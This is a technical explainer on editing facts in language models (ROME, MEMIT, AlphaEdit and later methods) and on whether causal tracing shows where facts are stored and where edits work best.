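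The matrix $C$ records how strongly the hidden units fire, and which fire together, across the stored keys. No one can list those keys, but the formula uses only their average products, which ROME estimates once from activations on Wikipedia text. Multiplying the new key by $C^{-1}$ shrinks the parts that are common among stored keys and keeps the rare ones. The overall scale of $C$ doesn't matter because it cancels between the numerator and denominator.

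In the example with three hidden units, the target key was $(2,0,1)$ and the unrelated key was $b = (0,3,1)$. An edit that used the plain target key leaked $0.2u$ onto the unrelated prompt. Now let $C = I + bb^\top$, as if the layer had stored $b$ once on top of a weak background in which all directions are equally common. Then

$$C^{-1}k_* = k_* - \tfrac{1}{11}\,b = \left(2,\, -\tfrac{3}{11},\, \tfrac{10}{11}\right), \qquad v = \tfrac{1}{54}\,(22,\, -3,\, 10).$$

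The edit still writes $u$ on the target, but on the unrelated prompt it writes only $(-9+10)/54 = 1/54$ of $u$, about a tenth of the earlier leak. The improvement comes mainly from the second hidden unit, which is zero on the target. A small negative entry for that unit therefore doesn't change what the edit writes on the target, and on the unrelated prompt it cancels most of the shared third unit's contribution.

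If $b$ were more common, the leak would shrink further, to 1/495 with $C = I + 10\,bb^\top$. To remove the leak completely, one can subtract the target key's component along $b$, which leaves $(2, -0.3, 0.9)$, and rescale. AlphaEdit, a later method, uses this kind of projection. The table compares these choices on the example's three prompts, including the reworded one with activations $(1,0,2)$.

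| How the edit chooses $v$ | Target | Unrelated | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain target key | 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| First hidden unit only | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Target key corrected with $C^{-1}$ | 1 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| Target key with $b$ projected out | 1 | 0 | 0.78 |

The edits in the last two rows avoid nearly all of the leak and keep almost all of the effect on the rewording, because they remove only the component that the target shares with $b$. In a real model, the stored keys fill far more of the space, so protecting them weakens that effect more.

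### What ROME achieved

ROME's results on the ZsRE questions were good but not exceptional. Meng, Bau and colleagues used it to make 10,000 separate edits to GPT-2 XL, each to a fresh copy of the model. The model gave the new answer to 99.8 per cent of the edited prompts and 88.1 per cent of their rewordings. Plain fine-tuning of one layer scored 99.6 and 82.1 per cent. MEND, which trains a second network to turn gradients into edits, scored 99.3 per cent on rewordings after training on the same kind of question. Locality hardly varied between methods, because ZsRE tests it on randomly chosen facts that an edit seldom affects.

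The methods differed much more clearly on CounterFact, because it tests locality on neighbouring subjects. In GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 100 per cent on efficacy, 96.4 on generalisation and 75.4 on locality, compared with a locality of 78.1 for the unedited model. Fine-tuning also scored 100 per cent on efficacy, but only 40.4 on locality. A version of fine-tuning that limited the size of the weight changes kept locality at 70.3, but generalisation fell to 48.7. On GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, ROME scored 99.9 on efficacy, 99.1 on generalisation and 78.9 on locality.

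The edits had a weaker effect on rewordings of the prompt. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer was on average 98 percentage points more probable than the old one on the edited prompt, but only 63 points more on rewordings.

In longer texts, ROME showed the same strengths and one weakness. After an edit that changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, ROME's model described Curie as a physician in several contexts. It still called Robert Millikan, another physicist, an astronomer, as it had before the edit, whereas MEND's model placed Millikan in medicine too. Fifteen volunteers then compared texts from ROME and from limited fine-tuning for 50 inserted facts. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but 1.3 times less likely to rate it as more fluent. This loss of fluency did not show up in the automatic scores.

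ROME also stores a fact in only one direction, from subject to object. An edit to "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" doesn't change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", because the second sentence has a different subject and therefore a different key. ROME also inserts only one fact at a time. Meng, Bau and colleagues intended it for studying how models store knowledge.

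### MEMIT: thousands of facts over several blocks

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) extended the method to large batches in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*. Their version, MEMIT, changes both the algebra and the number of matrices edited.

With thousands of new facts, requiring every one to hold exactly could force large changes elsewhere. MEMIT therefore minimises the total squared error over old and new pairs together. If the columns of $K_1$ are the new keys and those of $R$ are the missing parts of their values, the solution is

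$$\Delta = R\,K_1^\top \big(C_0 + K_1K_1^\top\big)^{-1}, \qquad C_0 = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[kk^\top].$$

The expectation is again an average over ordinary text, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the old keys. A typical value is 15,000, which gives them the weight of 15,000 typical old keys against the new facts. Unlike in ROME, the size of $C_0$ affects the edit. In the small example, with $C_0 = I + bb^\top$, MEMIT's formula writes only $54/65$, or 83 per cent, of $u$ on the target and leaks $1/65$ on the unrelated prompt. If the old keys have ten times as much weight, the write on the target falls to 33 per cent.

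MEMIT spreads the edit over several down-projections, because smaller changes to each matrix tend to be more robust. In GPT-J it edits blocks 3 to 8. For each fact, it first uses gradient descent to find a change to the residual stream after block 8, at the subject's last token, that makes the model give the new answer. It then edits block 3 to supply a sixth of the required change, block 4 to supply a fifth of what is still missing, and so on up to block 8, which has to supply all of the rest. MEMIT runs the model again after editing each block, because editing one block alters the activations that serve as keys in the next.

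Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues compared MEMIT with ROME on GPT-J, applying ROME's edits one at a time. ROME worked well for 10 edits but began to deteriorate at 32. After 10,000 ZsRE edits, MEMIT scored 96.7 per cent on efficacy and 89.7 per cent on rewordings. It answered 26.6 per cent of the unrelated questions correctly, compared with 27.0 per cent for the original model. ROME's corresponding scores were 21.0, 19.6 and 0.9 per cent.

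On 10,000 CounterFact edits, MEMIT reached 98.9 per cent efficacy, 88.6 per cent generalisation and 73.7 per cent locality, compared with 83.5 per cent locality for the original model. ROME scored about 50 per cent on all three, roughly the same as guessing between the two answers. Fine-tuning reached 99.4 per cent efficacy, but the fine-tuned model produced badly repetitive text. MEMIT also worked on the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, though with lower generalisation (82.2 per cent).

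For small batches, ROME still generalised better than MEMIT, with slightly lower locality. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues think this is likely because ROME forces the new value to hold exactly, while MEMIT only approximates it. Some relations were also harder to edit than others. For example, every method had trouble changing which sport an athlete plays.

### AlphaEdit: keeping the change away from stored keys

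The 10,000 facts in that test went into the model as one batch, but in practice new facts arrive over time. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) found in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* that damage to other facts builds up when MEMIT edits the same model repeatedly. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) argue in *AlphaEdit* that this happens because MEMIT gives too little weight to old facts when it balances them against new ones. Their method removes this balancing and restricts the edit to directions that stored keys hardly use.

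AlphaEdit first collects the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia as the columns of a matrix $K_0$, and calculates the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^\top$. An eigenvector with a large eigenvalue is a direction that many stored keys share. An eigenvalue of zero means that no stored key has any component in that direction. These empty directions make up the null space, and the matrix $P$ projects onto it. Since $PK_0 = 0$, any change of the form $\Delta P$ leaves the output for every key in $K_0$ as it was:

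$$(W + \Delta P)\,K_0 = WK_0.$$

If $K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits, the two methods' updates are

$$\Delta_{\text{MEMIT}} = RK_1^\top\big(K_pK_p^\top + K_1K_1^\top + K_0K_0^\top\big)^{-1},$$

$$\Delta_{\text{AlphaEdit}} = RK_1^\top P\big(K_pK_p^\top P + K_1K_1^\top P + I\big)^{-1}.$$

The projection takes over the role of $K_0K_0^\top$, and the identity matrix $I$ comes from a penalty on the size of the change. Because of that penalty, AlphaEdit also falls short of its target. In the three-unit example, it leaks nothing, but it writes only $4.9/5.9$ of $u$, again 83 per cent.

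Fang and colleagues tested the methods on 2,000 CounterFact edits in 20 successive batches of 100. Each cell lists efficacy, generalisation and locality as percentages.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | GPT-J | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 7.9 / 10.6 / 89.5 | 16.2 / 18.6 / 83.1 | 22.2 / 24.3 / 78.5 |
| ROME | 64.4 / 61.4 / 49.4 | 57.5 / 54.2 / 52.1 | 54.6 / 51.2 / 52.7 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 / 64.7 / 51.6 | 98.6 / 95.5 / 63.6 | 94.7 / 85.8 / 60.5 |
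| AlphaEdit | 98.9 / 94.2 / 67.9 | 99.8 / 96.4 / 75.5 | 99.5 / 94.0 / 66.4 |

AlphaEdit's advantage over MEMIT depends heavily on the model. On GPT-J, MEMIT already had nearly perfect efficacy, and AlphaEdit mainly improved locality. On Llama 3 8B, MEMIT broke down but AlphaEdit did not, including on ZsRE, where AlphaEdit reached 94.5 per cent efficacy and MEMIT 34.6.

AlphaEdit's locality on Llama 3 was still more than 20 points below the unedited model's, even though in theory the projection leaves outputs unchanged. That guarantee covers only the keys in $K_0$, and even for those it is approximate in practice, because the sample has far more keys than a key has entries. Few eigenvalues are therefore exactly zero, and AlphaEdit treats all those up to 0.01 as zero. CounterFact's neighbouring subjects are also a hard case for this approach. Another landmark in Seattle may share with the Space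 Needle the very directions that seldom appear in the Wikipedia sample, and the projection allows the edit to change outputs along these directions.

### What the 2026 editors keep and change

Newer editing methods still treat the down-projection as a linear memory. They differ in how they choose the value, which keys they use, and which old keys they protect.

*DOW-KE* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) first checked whether multi-block edits deliver the intended change. With AlphaEdit on Llama 3 8B, about a third of the required change to the residual stream was still missing after all five edited blocks had contributed. Each block wrote only about half of its assigned share, because the terms that protect old knowledge shrink the write, as in the small example. That alone would leave about a quarter of the change missing. Later blocks also weaken and distort what earlier ones have written,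 which could account for the rest of the shortfall.

Enlarging the whole edit doesn't solve this. When Chen and colleagues scaled AlphaEdit's changes up, efficacy and generalisation rose but locality fell. The combined score was highest when they scaled the changes down to 0.9 of their original size.

MEMIT's and AlphaEdit's updates are both a product $\Delta = RB$, where $B$ depends only on the keys and determines which inputs the edit responds to, and $R$ determines what it writes. DOW-KE keeps a $B$ of this kind but, instead of calculating $R$, finds the written vectors by gradient descent through the whole model. It optimizes all edited blocks at once to raise the probability of the new answer, so the training signal includes any loss between blocks. A second projection, on the output side, steers the written vectors away from the directions that the layer's outputs on unrelated text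 mostly occupy.

In the same test of 2,000 CounterFact edits on Llama 3 8B, DOW-KE scored 99.9, 96.6 and 78.9 per cent. Its locality, the last figure, is 11 points above AlphaEdit's. Most of that difference comes from how DOW-KE chooses which directions to protect. It takes the most common ones until they account for a set share of the keys' total energy. When Chen and colleagues gave AlphaEdit the same rule, its locality rose to 77.6, with generalisation at 90.1. Optimising the weights directly raised generalisation to 95.6 at nearly the same locality, so direct optimisation mainly improves how well edits carry over to rewordings.

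DOW-KE had the best combined score in five of six combinations of model and dataset. The exception was CounterFact on GPT-2 XL, where it scored 87.7 and BLUE scored 89.5. BLUE is a 2025 method that edits only the first and last blocks of the range and gives each its own target. Chen and colleagues took most of the other methods' scores from earlier papers instead of rerunning the methods, so small differences mean little.

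ManiEdit, by Liu and colleagues, keeps the closed-form calculation but applies it to long passages of text. A passage has no single subject whose last token could supply the key. Earlier methods cut the passage into pieces, for example of fixed length, and took a key from the end of each piece. ManiEdit places the cuts at tokens whose keys have a high leverage score, $k^\top \Sigma^{-1} k$, where $\Sigma$ is the average of $kk^\top$ over ordinary text. Up to scale, this is the denominator in ROME's formula. Liu and colleagues prove that the least possible disturbance to other outputs, for a required change $u$, is

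$$\frac{\|u\|^2}{k^\top \Sigma^{-1} k},$$

so an unusual key is cheap to edit and a common one is expensive. With the example's $C$ in place of $\Sigma$, writing $u$ at the key $(2,0,1)$ costs $0.20\,\|u\|^2$. Writing it at $(0,3,1)$, the direction already in use, costs $1.1\,\|u\|^2$, more than five times as much.

AlphaEdit bars changes along the directions of pretrained knowledge and only penalises interference with earlier edits. ManiEdit does the reverse, using a projection to protect earlier edits and penalising changes to pretrained knowledge in proportion to how common each direction is. Liu and colleagues argue that AlphaEdit's strict rule leaves too little room for new facts. ManiEdit's protection of earlier edits is not exact. Its formula fits the new text as if the model would apply the projected change $\Delta P$, but the method adds $\Delta$ itself, which can still somewhat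 affect the layer's outputs for the earlier keys.

After 500 successive edits to Llama 3 8B on UnKEBench, a set of long answers, ManiEdit's outputs scored 76.2 on BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning to the target text. The best competing method scored 62.4 and MEMIT scored 2.0. On Qwen2.5-7B, ManiEdit led the same competing method by only 1.5 points. ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the wording matches in order, was below 40 on both models, so the edited models mostly conveyed the content of a passage without reproducing its text. Adding ManiEdit's choice of keys to EvoEdit, another projection method, raised ROUGE-L on rewordings in all six settings, by up to 13 points.

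MuEdit, by Liang and colleagues, deals with edits from different kinds of tasks, such as factual questions, Chinese-language knowledge and sentiment classification. Each task has its own keys to protect and so leaves its own set of free directions, and an edit that has to spare two tasks can use only the directions that are free in both. Liang and colleagues measure the loss with a conflict index,

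$$1 - \frac{\text{number of directions free in both tasks}}{\text{number of directions free in the more restrictive task}}.$$

If one task leaves 1,000 free directions, another leaves 1,500 and they share 400, the index is 0.6. MuEdit orders the tasks so that neighbouring tasks conflict little. When two neighbours still conflict badly, it stops protecting the least important directions of one of them. At each step it protects only the two preceding tasks, because protecting all earlier tasks could leave almost no free directions.

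Liang and colleagues edited Llama 3 8B on five tasks in sequence, with 500 examples each. At the end of the sequence, AlphaEdit's generalisation on ZsRE was 24 per cent with the default task order and 51 per cent with the best order. MuEdit's was 80 per cent with the default order and 85 per cent with the best. Task order therefore greatly affected AlphaEdit's results, but most of MuEdit's advantage must come from how it selects what to protect.

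Not every new editor keeps the key-based structure. Chen and colleagues describe LOKI, a June 2026 method that uses gradient descent to determine both what an edit writes and which inputs it responds to, within directions that preserve existing knowledge. DOW-KE, ManiEdit and MuEdit fix the keys in advance and change only down-projections. On Llama 3 8B, DOW-KE and MuEdit both edit blocks 4 to 8. Chen and colleagues took that range from the standard setup for such methods, which is based on causal tracing.

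## Are facts stored in the MLPs, and does that settle where to edit?

Editors such as ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit change down-projections in early or middle blocks because causal tracing pointed to the MLPs there. This choice rests on two assumptions, that those MLPs store the model's facts and that a fact is best changed where the model stores it. The evidence for the first is fairly good, although attention can store facts as well. The second has mostly failed in tests.

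### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues developed causal tracing to find which internal activations carry a fact. For example, GPT-2 XL should continue the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The method runs the model on this prompt three times. The first run is normal, and the researchers save every activation. In the second, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which obscures the building's identity and makes "Seattle" much less likely. The third run repeats the noise but restores one saved activation before the rest of the network runs. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, the restored activation contained much of the information needed to predict it.

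If $P$ is the probability of the right answer $o$ in the clean run and $P_*$ its probability in the noisy run, then

$$\text{total effect} = P(o) - P_*(o), \qquad \text{indirect effect} = P_{*,\,\text{restored}}(o) - P_*(o).$$

Meng, Bau and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, using ten samples of noise for each. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer from 27.0 to 8.5 per cent, a total effect of about 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single residual-stream vector had a large effect at the last token of the prompt in late blocks, which is unsurprising because the model predicts from that vector. It also had a large effect at the last token of the subject in the middle of the network, where restoring the vector at block 15 recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss.

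To separate the effects of the MLP and attention in each block, they restored only the MLP outputs or only the attention outputs. Restoring a single block's output had almost no effect, so they restored the outputs of ten neighbouring blocks at a time. At the subject's last token, the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the prompt's last token, where restoring its outputs in a window around block 32 raised the probability of the right answer by 8 points, to 16.5 per cent. Attention's largest effect was therefore slightly bigger than the MLPs', but it came after the model had processed the subject.

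The ten-block windows make the location imprecise. The MLP effect peaked in a window centred on block 17, which covers blocks 13 to 22, about a fifth of the network. The best location also varied between facts. Restoring the best single location for all facts brought the right answer's probability back to 15.0 per cent, while choosing the best location for each fact brought it to 23.6 per cent. Some of that difference comes from picking the highest of many noisy values.

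A vector in an early block could help because it already contains the fact, or because later MLPs use it to look the fact up. To distinguish these, Meng, Bau and colleagues restored the vectors again while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their noisy values. Vectors from the lowest blocks then lost their effect, while those from higher blocks kept most of it. Freezing the attention outputs instead produced no such contrast. This is the paper's best evidence that the middle MLPs recall facts by taking in a vector that identifies the subject and adding information about that subject.

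Traces of GPT-J and GPT-NeoX looked similar, but attention in the first few blocks had a clearer effect at the subject's last token. Meng, Bau and colleagues thought attention weights might play a larger part in storing facts in those models.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" concludes that middle MLPs recall facts about a subject at its last token, that their outputs add up in the residual stream, and that attention in later blocks copies the result to the end of the prompt. It also proposes that any middle MLP could store any fact equally well. If so, tracing a particular fact cannot show which middle block to edit.

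### Knowledge neurons and the recall pathway

Damai Dai and colleagues had already looked for facts in individual hidden units. Their Knowledge Neurons method uses gradients to estimate how much each unit contributes to the right answer, and selects the units that contribute most. To check the selection, they turned those units' activations up or down and observed whether the model expressed the fact more or less strongly.

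This kind of check shows that the chosen units influence the fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) points out that it doesn't show that an edit has to change those units, or that they are the best ones to edit. The same change might be possible elsewhere in the network.

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), by Mor Geva and colleagues, describes how a fact moves through a model. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), by Guo, Syed and colleagues, builds on that account and on a study by Neel Nanda and colleagues of how models recall facts about athletes. In the prompt "Tiger Woods plays the sport of", the model first has to combine the tokens of the name, since "Woods" alone could refer to many people. MLPs then add attributes of the person, including the sport, to the vector at the end of the name. Finally,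 attention at the end of the prompt extracts the sport, and the model turns it into the next word.

The pathway accounts for both places where tracing found large effects, because enrichment happens at the subject's last token and extraction happens at the prompt's last token. It also means that a fact can be in the residual stream without appearing in the model's output, which matters when the aim is to remove the fact.

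### Attention can also store facts

Causal tracing measures what particular trained models do, so it cannot show that only MLPs can store facts. Experiments with models trained from scratch show that attention can store them too.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained GPT-2-style models on biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. Because the facts were random, they could calculate how many bits of information a model must have stored to reach its accuracy. Once the models had seen each fact 1,000 times, they held about 2 bits per parameter, regardless of their size or shape. (*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of about 3.6 bits, from research that measured memorisation.)

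With every MLP removed, each attention parameter stored as much as the average parameter did before. In a standard GPT-2 block of width $d$, attention has about $4d^2$ parameters and the MLP about $8d^2$, so a model without MLPs stores about a third as much in its blocks.

MLPs helped when facts were rarer. After 100 exposures, the normal models stored about 1 bit per parameter, and removing the MLPs cut that by a factor of more than 1.5. Reducing the size of the MLPs by a quarter made almost no difference. MLPs seem to help a model learn a fact from fewer exposures, without raising the limit on what each parameter can hold. Most facts in ordinary text are rare, so this could be one reason real models rely on MLPs for them. Gated MLPs, the kind in Qwen3.5, were worse at this than plain ones. At 100 exposures, GPT-2 stored up to 1.3 times as much per parameter as models with the LLaMA design,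 and Allen-Zhu and Li traced the difference to the gate.

They also mention an experiment, left out of the paper, that removed a model's last block. If each of the $L$ blocks held its own equal share of the facts, a fraction $1 - 1/L$ should remain, or about 92 per cent in a model with 12 blocks. In models close to their storage limit, much less could remain, which suggests that many facts depend on several blocks together.

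*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) proves that a single-block transformer can store facts in either its attention layer or its MLP. In the paper's task, the prompt contains a subject such as "France" and a relation such as "capital", scattered among irrelevant tokens, and the model has to answer "Paris".

In the solution that uses only attention, the query and key projections pick out the tokens "France" and "capital". The value and output projections then turn "France" into the sum of the vectors for every answer about France, and "capital" into the sum of the vectors for every capital. Paris is in both sums and scores about 2. The French president is only in the first and Rome only in the second, so each scores about 1. In the other solution, attention only copies the vectors for "France" and "capital" to the end of the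 prompt, and the MLP maps their sum to "Paris".

Either solution works when the matrices that store the facts have as many parameters as there are facts, up to logarithmic factors. A linear memory can hold this many because errors from overlapping keys are harmless as long as the right answer still scores highest. A $d \times d$ matrix can store on the order of $d^2$ associations, compared with $d$ if all keys had to be perpendicular. With $d = 1{,}024$, that is about a million instead of a thousand, ignoring logarithmic factors.

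When Nichani and colleagues trained such models, the number of facts learned grew in proportion to the total number of parameters. On one set of 1,024 facts, a model with a smaller MLP could still reach nearly 100 per cent accuracy if its attention was larger, though attention always had to be large enough to find the two relevant tokens. These results, from tiny models on an artificial task, show that attention can store facts. Nichani and colleagues leave open how far large language models use it for this.

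Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Knowledge Updates*, tried to measure attention's share in current models, for an editor called IntAttn-Edit that changes both parts of a block. They ran causal tracing on Qwen2.5-7B with 1,000 prompts. The MLPs had their largest effects in middle blocks at the subject's last token, as in GPT-2 XL. Attention had its largest effects within the first five blocks, at the middle and last tokens of the subject. They then defined attention's share as

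$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_{\text{attention}} \text{LD}}{\sum_{\text{attention}} \text{LD} + \sum_{\text{MLP}} \text{LD}},$$

where LD is the fraction of the lost score difference between the right answer and a common wrong one that returns when they restore one block's output. Based on these measurements, they set $\alpha$ to 0.3 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.1 for Mistral-7B.

These shares are smaller than the paper's description of attention as "equally critical" suggests, and they are hard to interpret as amounts of stored knowledge. Restoring each of two adjacent blocks may recover the same information, so adding their effects can count it twice. Early attention also combines the tokens of the subject's name. Causal tracing adds noise to those tokens, so restoring early attention could help the model recognise the Space Needle without supplying any fact about it.

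Results for broader abilities are similarly ambiguous. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that disabling certain attention heads removes particular capabilities, but a head can be essential because it moves information stored elsewhere. On present evidence, MLPs are probably the main store of facts about a subject in trained language models. Attention also contributes, but no one has measured well how much.

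### Does tracing show where to edit?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested, for individual facts, whether an edit works best where the model stores the fact. If it does, a fact whose trace peaks in block 16 should be easier to edit in that block than a fact whose trace peaks in block 4.

"Does Localization Inform Editing?" traced 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J knows through the model's MLPs, restoring five neighbouring blocks at a time. For each block, it recorded the largest effect at any token, as a fraction of the probability that noise had removed from the correct answer. In the Space Needle example, noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, so restoring it to 0.5 would count as an effect of 0.54. Many facts peaked outside blocks 3 to 8, the range that MEMIT edits in GPT-J. Some peaked in the first three blocks and others in blocks 15 to 19.

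They then used ROME to replace each fact with a false one, separately in nine of the model's 28 blocks. They scored each edit by how far it raised the probability of the new answer, as a fraction of the largest possible rise:

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}.$$

In block 5, ROME's usual choice for GPT-J, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13). In most other blocks the correlation was near zero. The choice of block alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

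That comparison is less decisive than it looks. ROME's average score was above 96 per cent in every tested block except the last, so the choice of block probably explains so much of the variation in scores mainly because edits to the last block fail. That leaves little variation for tracing to explain. However, the result held when Hase, Bansal and colleagues used other scores, including generalisation and locality, when they switched to GPT-2 XL or to ZsRE questions, and when they set activations to zero instead of restoring them.

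"Does Localization Inform Editing?" also examines whether causal tracing could predict success for other kinds of edit. Causal tracing restores the true answer when the prompt is noisy, whereas ROME makes the model give a false answer to a clean prompt. The paper therefore defines four more editing problems, some of them closer to what tracing does. The table shows all five for the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in".

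| Editing problem | Prompt | Aim of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Clean | Make "Sweden" more likely |
| Tracing reversal | Clean | Make the model give the answer it gives when the subject is noisy |
| Fact erasure | Clean | Make "Spain" less likely |
| Fact amplification | Clean | Make "Spain" even more likely |
| Fact forcing | Noisy subject | Make "Spain" more likely |

They tried each problem with ROME, with MEMIT, and with fine-tuning of one block or five. On average, the choice of block explained 58.5 per cent of the variance in success, which left much more for tracing to explain than in the first experiment. But after accounting for the choice of block, tracing where the model stored a fact explained at most a further 3.2 per cent, even when the goal was to erase that fact.

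Tracing did best on fact forcing with fine-tuning, where it added about 3 per cent, compared with about 1.5 per cent in the other experiments. Fact forcing has the same noisy input and the same goal as tracing. Hase, Bansal and colleagues compared the five problems and concluded that the noisy input caused the improvement. Choosing a different answer, or lowering a probability instead of raising it, made little difference. Fact forcing has no practical use, and even for that problem an editor would do better to ignore the trace and always choose an early or middle block.

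### Why an edit can work away from the stored fact

Tracing identifies which activations are enough to restore the old answer, while an edit has to be made where it can produce a new one. These places can differ because every block adds its output to the same residual stream.

Suppose five middle blocks each add one unit in favour of "Seattle". An edit to a sixth block could add eight units in favour of "Paris" and outweigh them, even if that block contributed nothing to the original fact. ROME finds its new value by gradient descent on the answer, so it can make that value as strong as necessary. Tracing would correctly locate the fact in the five blocks, but it would not show whether the edit to the sixth would succeed.

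Hase and colleagues offer much the same explanation: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They are puzzled that ROME can apparently override what five or ten blocks have accumulated by editing a single block elsewhere, because later blocks depend on what earlier ones have written, and swapping blocks arbitrarily does great damage. Meng, Bau and colleagues, by contrast, cited evidence that reordering blocks makes little difference to support their proposal that any middle MLP could store any fact. Within the middle of the network, that proposal predicts what Hase and colleagues found.

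Tracing still helped to design the editors. It drew attention to the subject's last token, and ROME works better on average when it writes its new value there than at other tokens. It also gave a reason to try middle MLPs, which turned out to be a good place to edit for most facts. Hase and colleagues ruled out using a fact's own trace to choose which block to edit, but they tested only short English statements and models of up to 6 billion parameters, and they edited only MLPs.

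If their explanation is right and an edit works by outweighing the old fact, the weights that stored that fact are still there. This matters a great deal for unlearning, which aims to remove the information, though it may not matter to someone who only wants the model to give a different answer.

### Edits to the MLPs that look facts up

Guo and colleagues agree that causal tracing is a poor guide to where to edit. In their experiments, editing the components it selected was often no better than updating the whole model. They argue that localisation methods of this kind measure only how a component affects the final answer, so they tend to select the late components that extract a fact and express it in the output. An edit there can leave the fact itself in the residual stream, where the model may still use it to answer a different question.

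They looked instead for the MLPs that first add the fact to the subject's vector. For athletes and their sports, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the sport from the activations after each block, and chose the blocks where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. CounterFact has too many different answers for this method, so they first found the attention heads and MLPs that act directly on the answer's score, and then the earlier MLPs that influence the answer most through those components.

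Guo and colleagues compared components chosen by tracing, by the lookup analysis and at random in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3 8B, keeping the number of parameters equal across the three methods. They fine-tuned only the selected components, rewarding the new answers and penalising changes to other facts and to general text. In the main test, they reassigned 16 or 64 athletes to a wrong sport.

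They then asked the edited models about the same athletes in multiple-choice form, a format the edits had not been trained on. Only the edits to lookup MLPs carried over to any useful extent. Models with those edits gave the new sport over 40 percentage points more often than models with any other choice of edited components. Training all MLPs, or a random selection of them, did not match this, so the advantage came from choosing particular MLPs.

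A second test measured whether the old facts were easy to recover. Guo and colleagues retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. If the edit had removed the facts, retraining on some athletes should not restore the sports of the others. The models recovered as much as 63 per cent of the lost accuracy on the other half after edits based on causal tracing, compared with about 20 per cent after edits to the lookup MLPs.

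After edits based on tracing, probes could still read the true sport almost perfectly in early blocks, but they did much less well after edits to the lookup MLPs. This evidence is weaker than the other two tests, partly because an edit cannot affect earlier blocks, so editing late components must leave the early activations unchanged. The researchers had also used the same kind of probe to choose the lookup blocks.

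The benefit varied with the task. On CounterFact, lookup edits again carried over best to multiple-choice questions and rewordings, and affected neighbouring subjects slightly less. But retraining recovered almost nothing whichever components the researchers had edited, so that test did not distinguish the methods. When they changed the sport of every basketball player to golf, and did the same for the other sports, most choices of components performed about equally well.

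These results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, who mainly measured whether an edit produced the wanted answer and never tried to recover the old one. Many blocks may be suitable for changing an answer, but fewer for removing the fact behind it. Guo and colleagues' findings are also about which MLPs to edit and do not single out the down-projection. Their edits could change all of an MLP's matrices, including the gate and up-projections.

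### Tests of localisation since 2025

Later tests support localisation only modestly. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared edits to the last three blocks of Gemma 3 with edits to blocks chosen by causal tracing. Tracing raised efficacy, generalisation and locality by less than half a point each. It raised the score on a stricter generalisation test from 70.9 to 75.0, but lowered the score on a stricter locality test by 2.4 points. Choosing blocks separately for each input raised strict generalisation slightly further, to 76.3, but lowered ordinary generalisation from 93.3 to 91.1. The paper did not test a fixed set of middle blocks, so the gain from tracing could come from avoiding the end of the network.

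*Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (Proud and Fram, 2026) tested four methods that locate a fact or concept in a model's weights, features or embeddings and then remove it. None clearly beat untargeted edits. In one experiment on film directors, deleting the located components lowered accuracy from 0.90 to between 0.66 and 0.70 before the damage spread to related facts. An untargeted method lowered accuracy by about 0.70, although the researchers did not check its side effects after a drop that large. In another experiment, the located edits were hard to reverse, but so were several edits to randomly chosen features. Tests of localisation therefore need a comparison with random locations, because without one a result like this could be mistaken for success. The four methods did not include Guo and colleagues' lookup method, so the finding does not contradict theirs.

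Localisation methods are also hard to verify, because no one knows where an ordinary model stores a given fact. *LACUNA* (2026) notes that scoring one method against the weights that another selects only shows whether the two agree. In its testbed, researchers choose which parameters will hold certain knowledge before the model sees the data, so they can check a method's answer against a known location. The paper also cites a 2025 finding that success in unlearning and editing does not depend causally on targeting the parameters that localisation methods select.

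In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) used an edit to search for a fact, reversing the usual order. They edited Gemma-2-2B with MEMIT, for example to move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, and looked for learned MLP features that became active or inactive. They chose MEMIT over ROME because, according to earlier research, facts are spread over several blocks. Changing a single feature rarely affected the answer much, so they forced groups of features on or off in the unedited model.

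The features that the edit had switched on raised the new answer's score by 10.0, while an equal number chosen only for their influence on the answer raised it by 5.9. The features that the edit had switched off were no better at suppressing the old answer than those chosen for influence. One would expect this asymmetry if edits mostly add a new answer on top of the old one. In that case, comparing a model before and after an edit would reveal more about the edit than about where the original fact was stored.

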